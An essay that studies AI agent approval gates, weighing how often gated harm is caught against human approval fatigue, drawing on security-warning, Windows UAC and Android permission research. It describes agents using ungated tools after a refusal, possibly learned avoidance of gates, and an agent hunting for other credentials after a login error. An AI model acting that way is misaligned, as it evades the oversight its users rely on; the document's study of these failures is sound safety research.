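# Do AI agents learn to avoid the actions that need human approval?

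## What an approval gate does and two ways it can fail

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and sending requests over the network. It reads the result of each step before choosing the next. Some steps can delete data or expose secrets, so many products have an approval gate, a rule that holds an action until a person, or an automated check in the person's place, allows it. A permission prompt is the message asking the person to allow the action. Much of the evidence about how well these prompts work comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's machine and show the prompts frequently.

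The safeguard can weaken if people stop examining the requests, or if the agent reaches the same result through actions that don't trigger a request, which leaves even an attentive person with nothing to examine. These problems need different remedies, but the statistic that companies most often publish, the share of requests that people approve, doesn't show which problem is occurring.

### One request, step by step

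Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to fix a bug, and the agent tries to run the project's tests. The language model cannot run anything by itself. It writes a command in its reply, which *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes as "a request, not a decision". The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, determines what happens next.

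The harness first compares the command with a list of rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode. In Manual mode, the developer sees a prompt with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to automated review; no. If the developer answers yes, the command runs, and the model receives the output and continues. If the developer answers no without a comment, the agent's turn ends. If the developer adds a comment, the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and keeps working.

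Answering "don't ask again" creates a standing allow rule. For shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), Claude Code saves the rule and applies it in later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent offers a version that lasts only until the session ends. Most such rules are probably sensible, since they spare users from approving the same test run repeatedly. But a rule can allow far more than the request that prompted it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand as of June 2026, and that many had allowed a whole scripting language, which in practice permits nearly anything. Rules also match a command's text, not its effect. Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule covers the form of the command the agent usually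 produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

Automated review replaces the person with a second model. Claude Code does this in auto mode, the default for new interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Most read-only actions and edits inside the project run without review, and a classifier reviews nearly all other actions that a rule hasn't already decided. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and continues. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a restricted environment called a sandbox, and the user chooses whether requests to step outside it go to the user or to a reviewing agent.

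Both products also have settings that skip prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in such a mode. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of these systems, also describes coarser designs, in which users approve a whole plan in one decision.

### Coverage and catch rate

How much harm does a gate stop? Two quantities settle it. Coverage is the share of harmful actions that trigger the gate at all. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests shown to a reviewer that the reviewer refuses. Then:

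**share of harmful actions stopped = coverage × catch rate**

If an agent attempts H harmful actions, G of them trigger the gate, and the reviewer refuses R of those, then the fraction of harmful actions refused is R/H = (G/H) × (R/G). This equation holds however people or agents behave.

"Harmful" has to include steps the user never authorized, even when they would seem harmless in another task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment with a simulated day of agent actions, makes this distinction by labeling each action as either required by the assigned task or overreach.

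The numbers in the table are invented. They assume that the agent also makes 900 harmless requests and that the reviewer approves every one.

| Situation | Coverage | Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 50% | 40 of 100 (40%) | 95.9% |
| Reviewer stops examining requests | 80% | 10% | 8 of 100 (8%) | 99.2% |
| Half the gated harmful actions move to ungated routes | 40% | 50% | 20 of 100 (20%) | 97.9% |
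| Agent attempts far less harm | 80% | 50% | 4 of 10 (40%) | 99.6% |

The approval rate rises in every row below the starting point, and it is highest where the agent has become safer and the gate works as before. A catch rate of 10% is plausible. When Anthropic slipped one dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid testers, the testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

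Raising coverage can also lower the catch rate. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the designer's dilemma that users approve by reflex when there are too many prompts, while the agent can do irreversible damage when there are too few. In the invented example, raising coverage from 80% to 100% gains nothing if the extra prompts lower the catch rate from 50% to 40%, because the gate still stops 40% of harmful actions. A narrow standing rule that removes only harmless prompts doesn't reduce coverage and may well improve the catch rate.

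Both kinds of loss occur in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without a prompt, which is a loss of coverage. In 31, the user approved a prompt that showed the command but not what it would do to the files, which is a loss of catch rate. The categories overlap slightly. Neither rate can be calculated from these reports, because they leave out the harmful actions that somebody stopped. The simulated-day experiment comes closer to measuring them. In one condition, a model decided which actions to pass on to the participant, and it passed on all seven overreaching ones, so coverage was complete. Yet in summarizing the experiment, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) say in *Let the Agent Do It?* that people explicitly approved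 most of the overreach.

### What a high approval rate can mean

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The comparison is only suggestive, because people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as taste.

An automated reviewer is a better comparison because it cannot get tired. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and refused 90.3% of the overreaching actions in a synthetic test set. So a reviewer can approve nearly all requests and still catch most overreaching actions, provided that most requests are harmless.

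At least three things can raise the approval rate. The first is habituation, a weaker response to a stimulus because it has been repeated. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes it for security warnings in both behaviour and brain activity. The second is workload, since a person with forty requests and a deadline may skip the reading even if every prompt is new. Either or both can cause approval fatigue, the common name for careless review when there are many requests. The third is justified trust, since a developer who has watched an agent behave well for months has good reason to approve more.

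*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tried to separate overload from habituation in medicine. It analysed the records of 112 primary-care clinicians whose software showed them reminders about recommended care. Clinicians became 30% less likely to act on a reminder with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely with each five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference. Clinicians' responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although habituation would predict a decline. Six is a small number, and the result may not carry over to permission prompts, but the study shows that "fatigue" can have quite different causes. Cutting uninformative alerts helps against overload,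 while changing how an alert looks helps against habituation.

Trust is the hardest of the three to judge. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites usage records showing that experienced Claude Code users switch on automatic approval more often and also interrupt the agent more often. These users seem to be shifting their attention rather than losing it. But trust earned by a good record can still lower the catch rate. If harmful requests become rare, checking each request seems less worthwhile, so reviewers can stop reading them and miss the few that are harmful.

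The three explanations make different predictions. If habituation is the cause, the catch rate should recover when the prompt's appearance changes. If workload is the cause, it should recover when reviewers have fewer requests or more time. If trust is the cause, reviewers should check less closely as the agent's record improves and more closely after a visible mistake. Testing these predictions requires measuring how often reviewers refuse requests they should refuse, because the approval rate doesn't show this.

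### Three meanings of "routing around"

The other failure concerns the agent, and the same phrase can describe three behaviours. In a hypothetical case, an agent runs out of disk space and asks to delete a folder of old logs, and the user refuses.

The agent might compress the logs instead, or ask for more space. Developers want agents to choose safer alternatives like these, which respect the refusal. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for its automated reviewer, a denial comes with instructions to continue only by a materially safer alternative, or else to stop and ask the user. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, given by Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer path four times and stopped to ask three times.

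Or, after the refusal, the agent might empty the same folder with a different tool that triggers no prompt. A tally of requests would then show one harmful action stopped, even though the logs are gone. So the identity gives an accurate picture only if the count includes the second, ungated attempt.

Both of these are rerouting, a response to a block within a single task. Learned avoidance is a trained tendency to choose ungated routes because going through the gate reduces reward. An agent with this tendency would pick the ungated tool from the start, in task after task, even if no one had refused a request. The user would see fewer prompts and might well be pleased. Trębacz and colleagues describe how pressure toward avoidance could arise when training optimizes the main agent to complete the user's task and an approval boundary becomes one more obstacle. Whether that pressure is strong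 enough to produce avoidance depends on how much reward the agent loses by going through the gate during training, which learning theory can make precise.

Safer alternatives and forbidden workarounds are hard to tell apart partly because a refusal is ambiguous. A user who refuses to let an agent delete the logs may object only to the method, or may want the logs kept. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users say which they mean. One developer they interviewed had refused several requests, watched the agent carry on without asking, and could not tell whether it had respected the limits. Joshi argues that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds, and that a refusal should name who or what refused and, for hard rules, forbid workarounds. Joshi leaves open whether models actually retry a refused action in another form.

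What a user has approved can be just as unclear. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examines dangerous actions that the company's classifier had let through. In most of them, the classifier had recognized the danger but mistakenly treated something the user had said earlier as consent to that particular step.

An agent can behave in any of these ways without being hostile to its user. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake about what the action will affect, hostile instructions planted in something the agent reads, and a goal of the model's own. The company tuned its classifier for overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had specific examples of them. In one, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and searched for other credentials instead of asking. An overeager action like this goes beyond what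 the user authorized in order to finish the user's task.

A single workaround is poor evidence of learned avoidance, because a capable model can improvise one from the task, the error message and general knowledge. To show learning, researchers would need to find that the model prefers ungated routes at the start of new tasks, before any refusal, and that this preference grows during training. The most convincing test would be to train two copies of a model in the same way, except that going through the gate lowers the reward for only one of them, and then compare their choices on new tasks where the gated and ungated routes are otherwise equally good. If the ungated route were shorter, the agent might choose it only because it had learned to take shorter routes.

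Instructions can also make an agent look as if it has learned to avoid approval gates. Auto mode, for instance, nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, and an agent that does so has not necessarily learned anything about gates. Records of everyday use are also hard to interpret, because users change the gate while the agent changes. In mid-2026 the share of Claude Code users with hand-written allow rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, so coverage could have fallen even if the agent's behaviour had not changed.

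## Controlled experiments on people who see repeated prompts

In an experiment, researchers choose what each person sees, so they can keep the approval gate fixed while they observe how the reviewer behaves. Most of the relevant experiments predate AI agents and used browser warnings, installation dialogs or app permissions. Like an agent's permission prompts, these have a frame that looks the same each time, and the information that should change the answer is in a line or two of text inside it.

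### Repeated warnings in a brain scanner

Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) point out in *From Warning to Wallpaper* that earlier researchers who blamed habituation when people clicked through warnings had only inferred it or measured it through a related behaviour. Someone who ignores a warning may have stopped noticing it, but may also have misunderstood it or decided it was a false alarm.

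Brain imaging measures habituation more directly. Functional MRI tracks blood flow changes that accompany neural activity, and the brain's response to a picture usually weakens when the picture repeats. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in visual-processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning and fell further with later ones. They also tested a "polymorphic" warning, whose appearance changes each time it is shown. People habituated to it substantially less in two experiments, one using brain scans and the other tracking the mouse cursor.

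Habituation partly wears off after a rest, so a single session might exaggerate the problem. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues therefore scanned fifteen people aged 19 to 29 at an American university on five consecutive days for *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017). *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) gives the full results. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Twenty warnings appeared four times a day unchanged. Another twenty appeared four times a day with a different alteration each time (a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom). The other 100 images showed ordinary software, and 20 of those were new each day. The researchers could separate habituation from general tiredness by comparing repeated images with new ones.

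Attention fell within each day and across the week. The average number of fixations (points where the gaze settles) dropped from 9.1 on the first day to about 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but by the fifth day the scans no longer showed a significant recovery. Within a day, each repeat reduced fixations by about 0.31 for unchanged warnings and 0.20 for changing ones. Across the week, the loss per showing was 0.115 for unchanged warnings and 0.091 for changing ones. People still habituated to the changing warnings, but about a third more slowly within a day and a fifth more slowly across the week.

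Vance and colleagues acknowledge that a person may glance at a familiar warning, recognise it and still respond safely. In the laboratory part of *Making & Breaking Interface Habits*, people made 80 choices like those in notification dialogs and became both faster and more accurate. To tell whether a reviewer has stopped paying attention, researchers therefore have to measure decisions, not just clicking speed.

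### Three weeks of app permissions

The second experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* began with 134 students, of whom 102 took part for long enough to count. Each weekday for three weeks, they used their own Android phones to install and rank three unfamiliar apps from an app store. The researchers had built the store, but the students believed that it had no connection with them. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app wanted. The students had instructions to refuse any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and they had passed a quiz on this list. They were also warned that they could lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

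The students saw an average of 4.74 permission screens a day, and 37% of them contained a forbidden permission. At the start, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the refusal rate had fallen to 55% among the 55 students whose screen always looked the same, but only to 76% among the 47 whose screen kept changing. The changing design rotated through sixteen variations, with a new set of four every four days. It reduced the drop in refusals from 32 percentage points to 11, a much larger benefit than one would expect from the eye-tracking results.

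Besides habituation, students could have made a reasoned judgment, even if a mistaken one, that the warnings were empty, because nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues reply that both groups had the same chance to learn this, yet students with changing screens kept refusing most risky apps. This is a good argument about the 21-point gap between the groups, but it doesn't explain the 11 points that the group with changing screens still lost. Impatience may account for some of that loss, since a student who refused an app had to go back to the list and find another.

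### Forcing attention to one line

Another remedy is to make people interact with the key line of the prompt. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several designs on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In the "swipe" design, the risky button stayed inactive until the person moved the cursor across the key line. In the "type" design, the person had to retype the line. Other designs used an animation or a delay.

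They first tried these designs on people who had never seen them. In one experiment, 2,277 people who thought they were evaluating online games saw a fake installation dialog. For some of them, the publisher's name was "Miicr0s0ft". The best designs cut unsafe choices by up to half. Printing the key line in yellow on black also worked surprisingly well.

A further experiment tested repetition by having 872 people dismiss as many dialogs as they could in up to five minutes. For the first 150 seconds, or the first 22 dialogs in two of the groups, the key line showed only a running count, and people could only answer "yes". The line then changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early. Among people who saw the plain dialog, 14% pressed "no" the first time they could, and about six in ten never did, even though every later dialog repeated the instruction. Showing the line in yellow on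 black did no better, at 15%, so its earlier success may have come from novelty. With the designs that forced a pause or an action, between 43% and 73% pressed "no" at the first chance, and retyping did best.

Everyone in that experiment had seen many dialogs before the change, so it couldn't show how much the repetition had reduced people's chance of noticing it. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added groups who saw only a few dialogs. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) later repeated part of the experiment with the same software. Each group had roughly 90 to 110 people, and the table gives the share who noticed the change at once.

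| Dialogs before the change | Plain, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

The researchers assigned the number of dialogs each person saw, so careless people could not end up in the 20-dialog group because they clicked faster. These experiments are therefore the clearest evidence that a run of harmless dialogs makes people notice less. With the plain dialog, the rate of noticing roughly halved in both experiments. In the 2014 experiment, it fell to a third across the full range, which included a group that clicked for 150 seconds.

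The evidence on swiping is less consistent. In 2014 swiping seemed to prevent the decline completely, but in the 2019 repeat, the rate of noticing fell from 55% to 37%, a drop that would happen by chance less than one time in fifty. People who had to swipe still noticed more often than people with the plain dialog at every level of repetition. The first swipe took a median of 37 seconds because people had to work out what to do. Even after practice, swiping added three or four seconds per prompt, which would add five to seven minutes a day for a developer who answers a hundred prompts.

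Busse and colleagues also ran a larger experiment to test whether people pay more attention when a mistake costs them money. They asked 1,236 participants to decide whether to open messages, and told them to accept only those signed by the University of Bonn. Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted a message from an unknown sender. (Afterwards, the researchers offered everyone the full bonus.) Compared with no bonus, the smaller payment lowered the rate of wrong acceptances by 12 percentage points and the larger one by 14. Seeing 20 dialogs first, instead of one, raised the rate by 16 points, and swiping cancelled nearly all of that increase. Small stakes therefore affected the rate nearly as much as repetition did, which matters for any experiment in which a careless approval has no consequences.

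### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The closest equivalent for AI agents is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Companies could also use seeded prompts like this one to check their reviewers routinely.

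The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a random error of about two percentage points either way. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode had allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. If testers had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, and had answered as they did in the experiment, the number of commands stopped would have risen from 937 to 943. Testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, against 13.6% overall, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for testers too. Testers might have looked more carefully if they had seen only the commands that auto mode allowed.

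These figures are catch rates, and a reviewer could reach 100% by refusing everything. A fair comparison of the two also requires knowing how many harmless commands each refused during the same sessions, which Anthropic does not report for the experiment. A classifier that blocks 89% of dangerous commands is much less useful if it also blocks 20% of harmless ones rather than 1%.

### Did repetition cause the decline?

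The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat through a session. The warning experiments make habituation a plausible explanation for the testers' decline. But Anthropic does not say that it randomly assigned the number of prompts before the dangerous one. If it didn't, the same figures could arise even if no tester became less careful.

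Suppose that half the testers read carefully, see 20 prompts an hour and always have a 21% chance of refusing a dangerous command. The other half click quickly, see 60 prompts an hour and always have a 5% chance. Each session lasts an hour, and the dangerous command appears at a random moment. Among testers who have seen fewer than ten prompts when it appears, careful readers outnumber fast clickers three to one, because they take 30 minutes to reach ten prompts and fast clickers take only ten. That group refuses 17% of the time. Only fast clickers get past 50 prompts, and they refuse 5% of the time. The overall rate is 13%. These invented testers reproduce all of Anthropic's human results almost exactly, even though no tester's chance of refusing changed during the session.

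The researchers would therefore have to decide in advance which prompt will contain the command for each tester, say the 5th or the 55th, rather than just choose a time at random. They would then have to account for testers who never get that far. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of testers in each group. If 100 people had seen 50 or more prompts, a 5% refusal rate would mean five refusals, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

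Auto mode's classifier didn't miss more of the commands shown late in a session, so those commands were probably not harder to recognise. Difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation for why people missed more of them.

Random assignment would show that a longer run of prompts causes worse reviewing, but not whether the reason is habituation, tiredness or growing trust. Anthropic reports no comparison that would separate these explanations, such as showing some testers a prompt that changes.

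Each extra harmless prompt repeats the frame and also makes danger rarer in the tester's experience. The pop-up experiments can't separate these two effects, because showing 20 harmless dialogs before one important change increases repetition and also makes the important change rarer. In the larger experiment by Busse and colleagues, people who saw 20 dialogs first also met dangerous messages less often afterwards. In the three-week app experiment, the mix of safe and risky screens stayed roughly constant by design, and students still refused fewer risky apps as the weeks passed. Rarity therefore can't be the only cause, though it probably adds to the problem for coding agents, because most of their requests are harmless.

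It is harder to judge how well the 13.6% figure applies outside the experiment. The testers had no code to lose, and some may have reasoned that a destructive command in a throwaway test environment did not matter. *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, a study of attention and habituation, notes that people are more likely to expose themselves to risk in a laboratory than in daily life, and the bonus experiment suggests that even 50 cents can make people more careful. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which ought to have made them more careful. On balance, I think developers working on valuable systems would catch more than one dangerous command in seven, but nobody has measured how many more.

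Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which suggests it doesn't expect them to approve six out of seven dangerous commands there too.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment in the post that announced auto mode as the new default. A company can bias such a comparison without falsifying anything, through its choice of commands, testers and published figures. For example, "clearly dangerous" commands may be the kind that a classifier built to block destructive actions handles best. These choices alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of 75 percentage points. But the exact catch rates, and especially the decline within a session, are less certain than the existence of a gap until someone outside the company repeats the experiment and assigns how many prompts each tester sees.

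### When people write the rules themselves

If people review poorly when prompts interrupt them, deciding in advance might work better. Ting Yan tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant sorted email, arranged a trip to the airport and finished some travel plans. The task required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other 7 went beyond it, and included buying a lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

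One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had sorted the actions beforehand, so eight ran automatically and the other ten needed the person's approval. Before the day began, each person in the third group wrote four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each rule, they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act.

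| Permission system | People | Average prompts | Overreach approved when prompted | Overreach blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| Self-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

After statistical adjustment, the self-written rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People completed nearly all the required actions under every system.

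The rules gave weak protection mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt, and participants approved most of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent 199 of the 245 overreaching actions back to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of those. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under a permissive rule, while "never" rules blocked 31. If this group had refused prompts as often as the people who reviewed every action, it would have blocked about 61% of the overreaching actions, almost the same share as the other group.

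It is unclear why they approved so much more. Selection may explain part of the difference, because people who had chosen "never" for private information no longer saw the prompts they would have refused. But this can't explain the difference in total blocking, which includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people who had set up rules felt the assistant was already under control, or took a prompt as a sign that their rules were working. Yan did not collect participants' reasons, and participants reported similarly high feelings of control under all three systems.

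Yan first assigned people at random, but later recruited more people only for the group that wrote their own rules. Among the 94 valid participants from the first wave, the gap between that group and the group asked to approve every action was slightly larger than in the full sample, at 25 points. The later recruitment therefore probably didn't create the result, though only 16 of those 94 people had written rules.

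A stricter rule would often have changed the outcome. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle similar situations. In 56 cases, a person who had answered "never" to the matching question later received a prompt for that action under an "ask first" rule. They approved it in 24 of those cases. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked both overreaching actions without stopping anything the task required, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask first" and only ten chose "never". Choosing "ask first" was understandable, since they didn't know what would come up during the day.

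This experiment also complicates the idea that fewer prompts improve reviewing, because the people who saw the most prompts blocked the most overreach. Overreach was common in the automated-review group, at seven of every ten prompts, yet people still approved nearly half of it. Eighteen actions are too few for much fatigue to develop, and some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Of the people who reviewed every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which wasn't part of the task but would be welcome to many travellers. Redesigning the prompt will mostly help with lapses of attention, and an approval can also reflect the reviewer's preferences.

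### From experiments to daily work

There is strong evidence that repetition weakens attention over minutes and days. It comes from brain scans that compared repeated images with new ones, pop-up experiments that assigned the number of dialogs, and three weeks of decisions about apps. Vance and colleagues conclude from the five-day study that single-session experiments can validly stand in for longer ones. That may hold for a working week, but not necessarily for months of use, because none of these experiments shows whether the decline eventually levels off, or at what point.

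Exposure also differs greatly. Students in the app experiment saw about 71 permission screens each over three weeks, whereas some of Anthropic's testers passed 50 prompts in one session. A developer who sees that many every day has less time to recover between them. The changing screens kept much of their effect for fifteen weekdays, but people might get used to the changes too. A prompt that jiggles a hundred times a day could also lead users to turn prompts off.

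Working on one's own projects could raise or lower the catch rate. Developers know their own code and have more to lose than a 50-cent bonus. They may also learn from a bad experience. In the bonus experiment, people who lost more money at their first mistake made slightly fewer mistakes afterwards. But Busse and colleagues caution that answering dialogs was their participants' main task, while security dialogs ordinarily interrupt some other task. A developer who wants a bug fixed quickly has a reason to click "yes" that no one in these experiments had.

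## Field studies of Windows, mobile and browser prompts

Windows, Android and the major web browsers had security prompts long before AI agents existed, and researchers have studied how people answered them on their own devices while doing their own tasks. The Windows records also cover the programs that triggered the prompts, which developers could rewrite to avoid triggering them. Most of these findings date from 2007 to 2013, and all of the products have changed since then.

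### User Account Control

Until Windows Vista came out in 2007, most people used Windows from an administrator account, and every program they started could change the whole system. Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), a prompt for administrator rights. In *User Account Control* (October 2008), Microsoft vice president Ben Fathi describes how UAC worked and what the company had learned from customers who shared their usage data.

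Under UAC, an administrator logged in with two sets of rights, standard and full, and programs started with the standard set. When a program needed full rights, Windows dimmed the screen and displayed a prompt on a separate desktop, where other software couldn't imitate it. Administrators only had to click to continue, while other users had to enter an administrator's credentials.

Home users with administrator rights approved 89% of these prompts in the original Vista and 91% after its first service pack, a large update released in 2008. Fathi worried that the number of prompts had led people to approve them out of habit. That may well be right, but people typically saw a prompt because they were installing software or changing a setting, so even a careful person would have approved nearly all of them. The rate also rose slightly while prompts were becoming rarer. Soon after Vista's release,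 half of all sessions included at least one prompt, and after the service pack a third did. (A session lasted from logging in to logging out, or 24 hours.)

In one of Microsoft's laboratory studies, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a UAC prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one at all. When Microsoft tested new designs that highlighted verified publishers and showed where a file came from, 83% could explain the prompt. But both figures measure understanding, and a person who knows why a prompt has appeared may still approve a harmful program.

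### How software makers responded

The prompts also put pressure on software makers, as Microsoft intended. CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008) quotes David Cross, who helped develop UAC, telling a security conference, "The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users." Cross said Microsoft wanted people to stop running as administrators and software makers to stop writing programs that needed administrator rights. If a program caused a prompt every time it started, its customers had a reason to complain to its maker.

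The pressure seems to have worked. The number of different programs and tasks that caused UAC prompts fell 78%, from 775,312 in the first months after Vista's release to 168,149 by August 2008. Rewritten programs probably account for only part of the fall, because people also install less software once they have set up a new computer. Other companies seem to have made more progress than Microsoft. Windows components caused 17 of the 50 most frequent prompts in the original Vista and 29 after the service pack, which Fathi attributes partly to other companies' work on their own programs.

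Windows itself has a good example of a rewrite that removed the need for administrator rights. Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich explains in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* (2009) that Windows XP required these rights even to look at the time zone in the control panel, because it did not separate the time zone from the system clock. Changing the clock can affect security, but changing the time zone only affects the displayed time. Vista separated the two, so a traveller with a standard account could change the time zone without a prompt. This did not reduce protection, because the action no longer involved administrator rights. Many older programs also needed these rights only because they saved their settings in a system area, when the user's own area would have worked as well.

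### Losing the prompt but keeping the power

A company can also remove a prompt without limiting what the program can do, as Microsoft did with some of its own software. In January 2009, Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* announced a default for Windows 7 with fewer prompts. Users would still see one when another company's program tried to change the system, but not when they changed Windows settings themselves. Microsoft argued that people could then concentrate on the remaining prompts.

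Some of the reduction came from more rewrites like the one for the time zone. But many Windows components still used administrator rights, and Windows 7 gave them these rights automatically. To qualify, a component had to carry Microsoft's digital signature for Windows code and be stored in a protected folder. Some types had to meet further conditions.

Users had been asking since the test versions of Vista for a way to exempt other programs too, often because one program they used every day kept prompting them. Microsoft refused, and Russinovich's reason was that developers would then avoid fixing their code. Letting only administrators add exemptions wouldn't have helped much, because an installer already receives administrator rights once and could use them to exempt its own program. The same problem can arise whenever software can grant itself a standing permission.

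Mozilla built a background service that installs Firefox updates without a UAC prompt. Firefox had a new version every six weeks, and each update had triggered a prompt. Mozilla's *Silencing Updates* argues that these prompts scared people away from the most secure version of the browser, and that people who saw fewer of them would be less likely to dismiss the important ones without thinking. Users still see the prompt when they first install Firefox, and they can choose to be asked about each update.

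The updater still needs elevated rights. Mozilla's *Application Update Design Principles* calls silent access to them "inherently dangerous" and, in place of the prompt, requires the service to run only a program that carries Mozilla's signature and is identifiable as the updater. This is a reasonable substitute, since few users could have judged an update better than a signature check can. But the service also gave attackers a new target. In April 2013, Mozilla (2013) disclosed a flaw in the service, fixed in Firefox 20, that could have let an attacker run other code with the system's own privileges.

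The number of prompts doesn't show whether a program has given up administrator rights or, like Firefox's updater, kept them and stopped causing prompts. A program that gives up its rights can do less harm, and the gate's coverage of the remaining harm needn't change, whereas one that keeps its rights without the prompt can do as much harm as before and coverage falls. Most of the decline in prompts that Microsoft measured by 2008 probably came from programs giving up rights, since Vista had no list of exemptions, but confirming this would have required checking which rights the programs still held.

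Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) describes a newer Windows feature that removes automatic elevation for the company's own components because malware can exploit it. The user has to authorize every administrative operation, so Microsoft warns that people may see more prompts. The company later disabled the feature for a time because of a reliability problem. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026), it is available again but off by default.

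### App permissions on Android

In 2011, Android users decided about an app's permissions once, on the last page before installation. That page listed what the app would be able to access, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online. They also interviewed another 25 in a laboratory and watched them choose and install an app on their own phones.

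In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% did not know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly, although the questions were fairly demanding. One required them to know that permission to read calendar entries doesn't let an app edit them.

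The researchers themselves had misunderstood one of the permissions. They wrote a question assuming, correctly, that the camera permission did not cover the photo library, but later discovered that any app could view or edit the library without any permission. Even a user who read and understood every request could not have protected those photos. Other researchers have since found apps that obtained protected data without the permission meant to control it.

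Still, about a quarter of the laboratory participants understood permissions reasonably well, and a fifth could describe in detail a time they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions. Felt and colleagues suggest that this minority could protect other users by reporting suspicious permissions in their reviews. That could work in an app store, because many people consider installing the same app.

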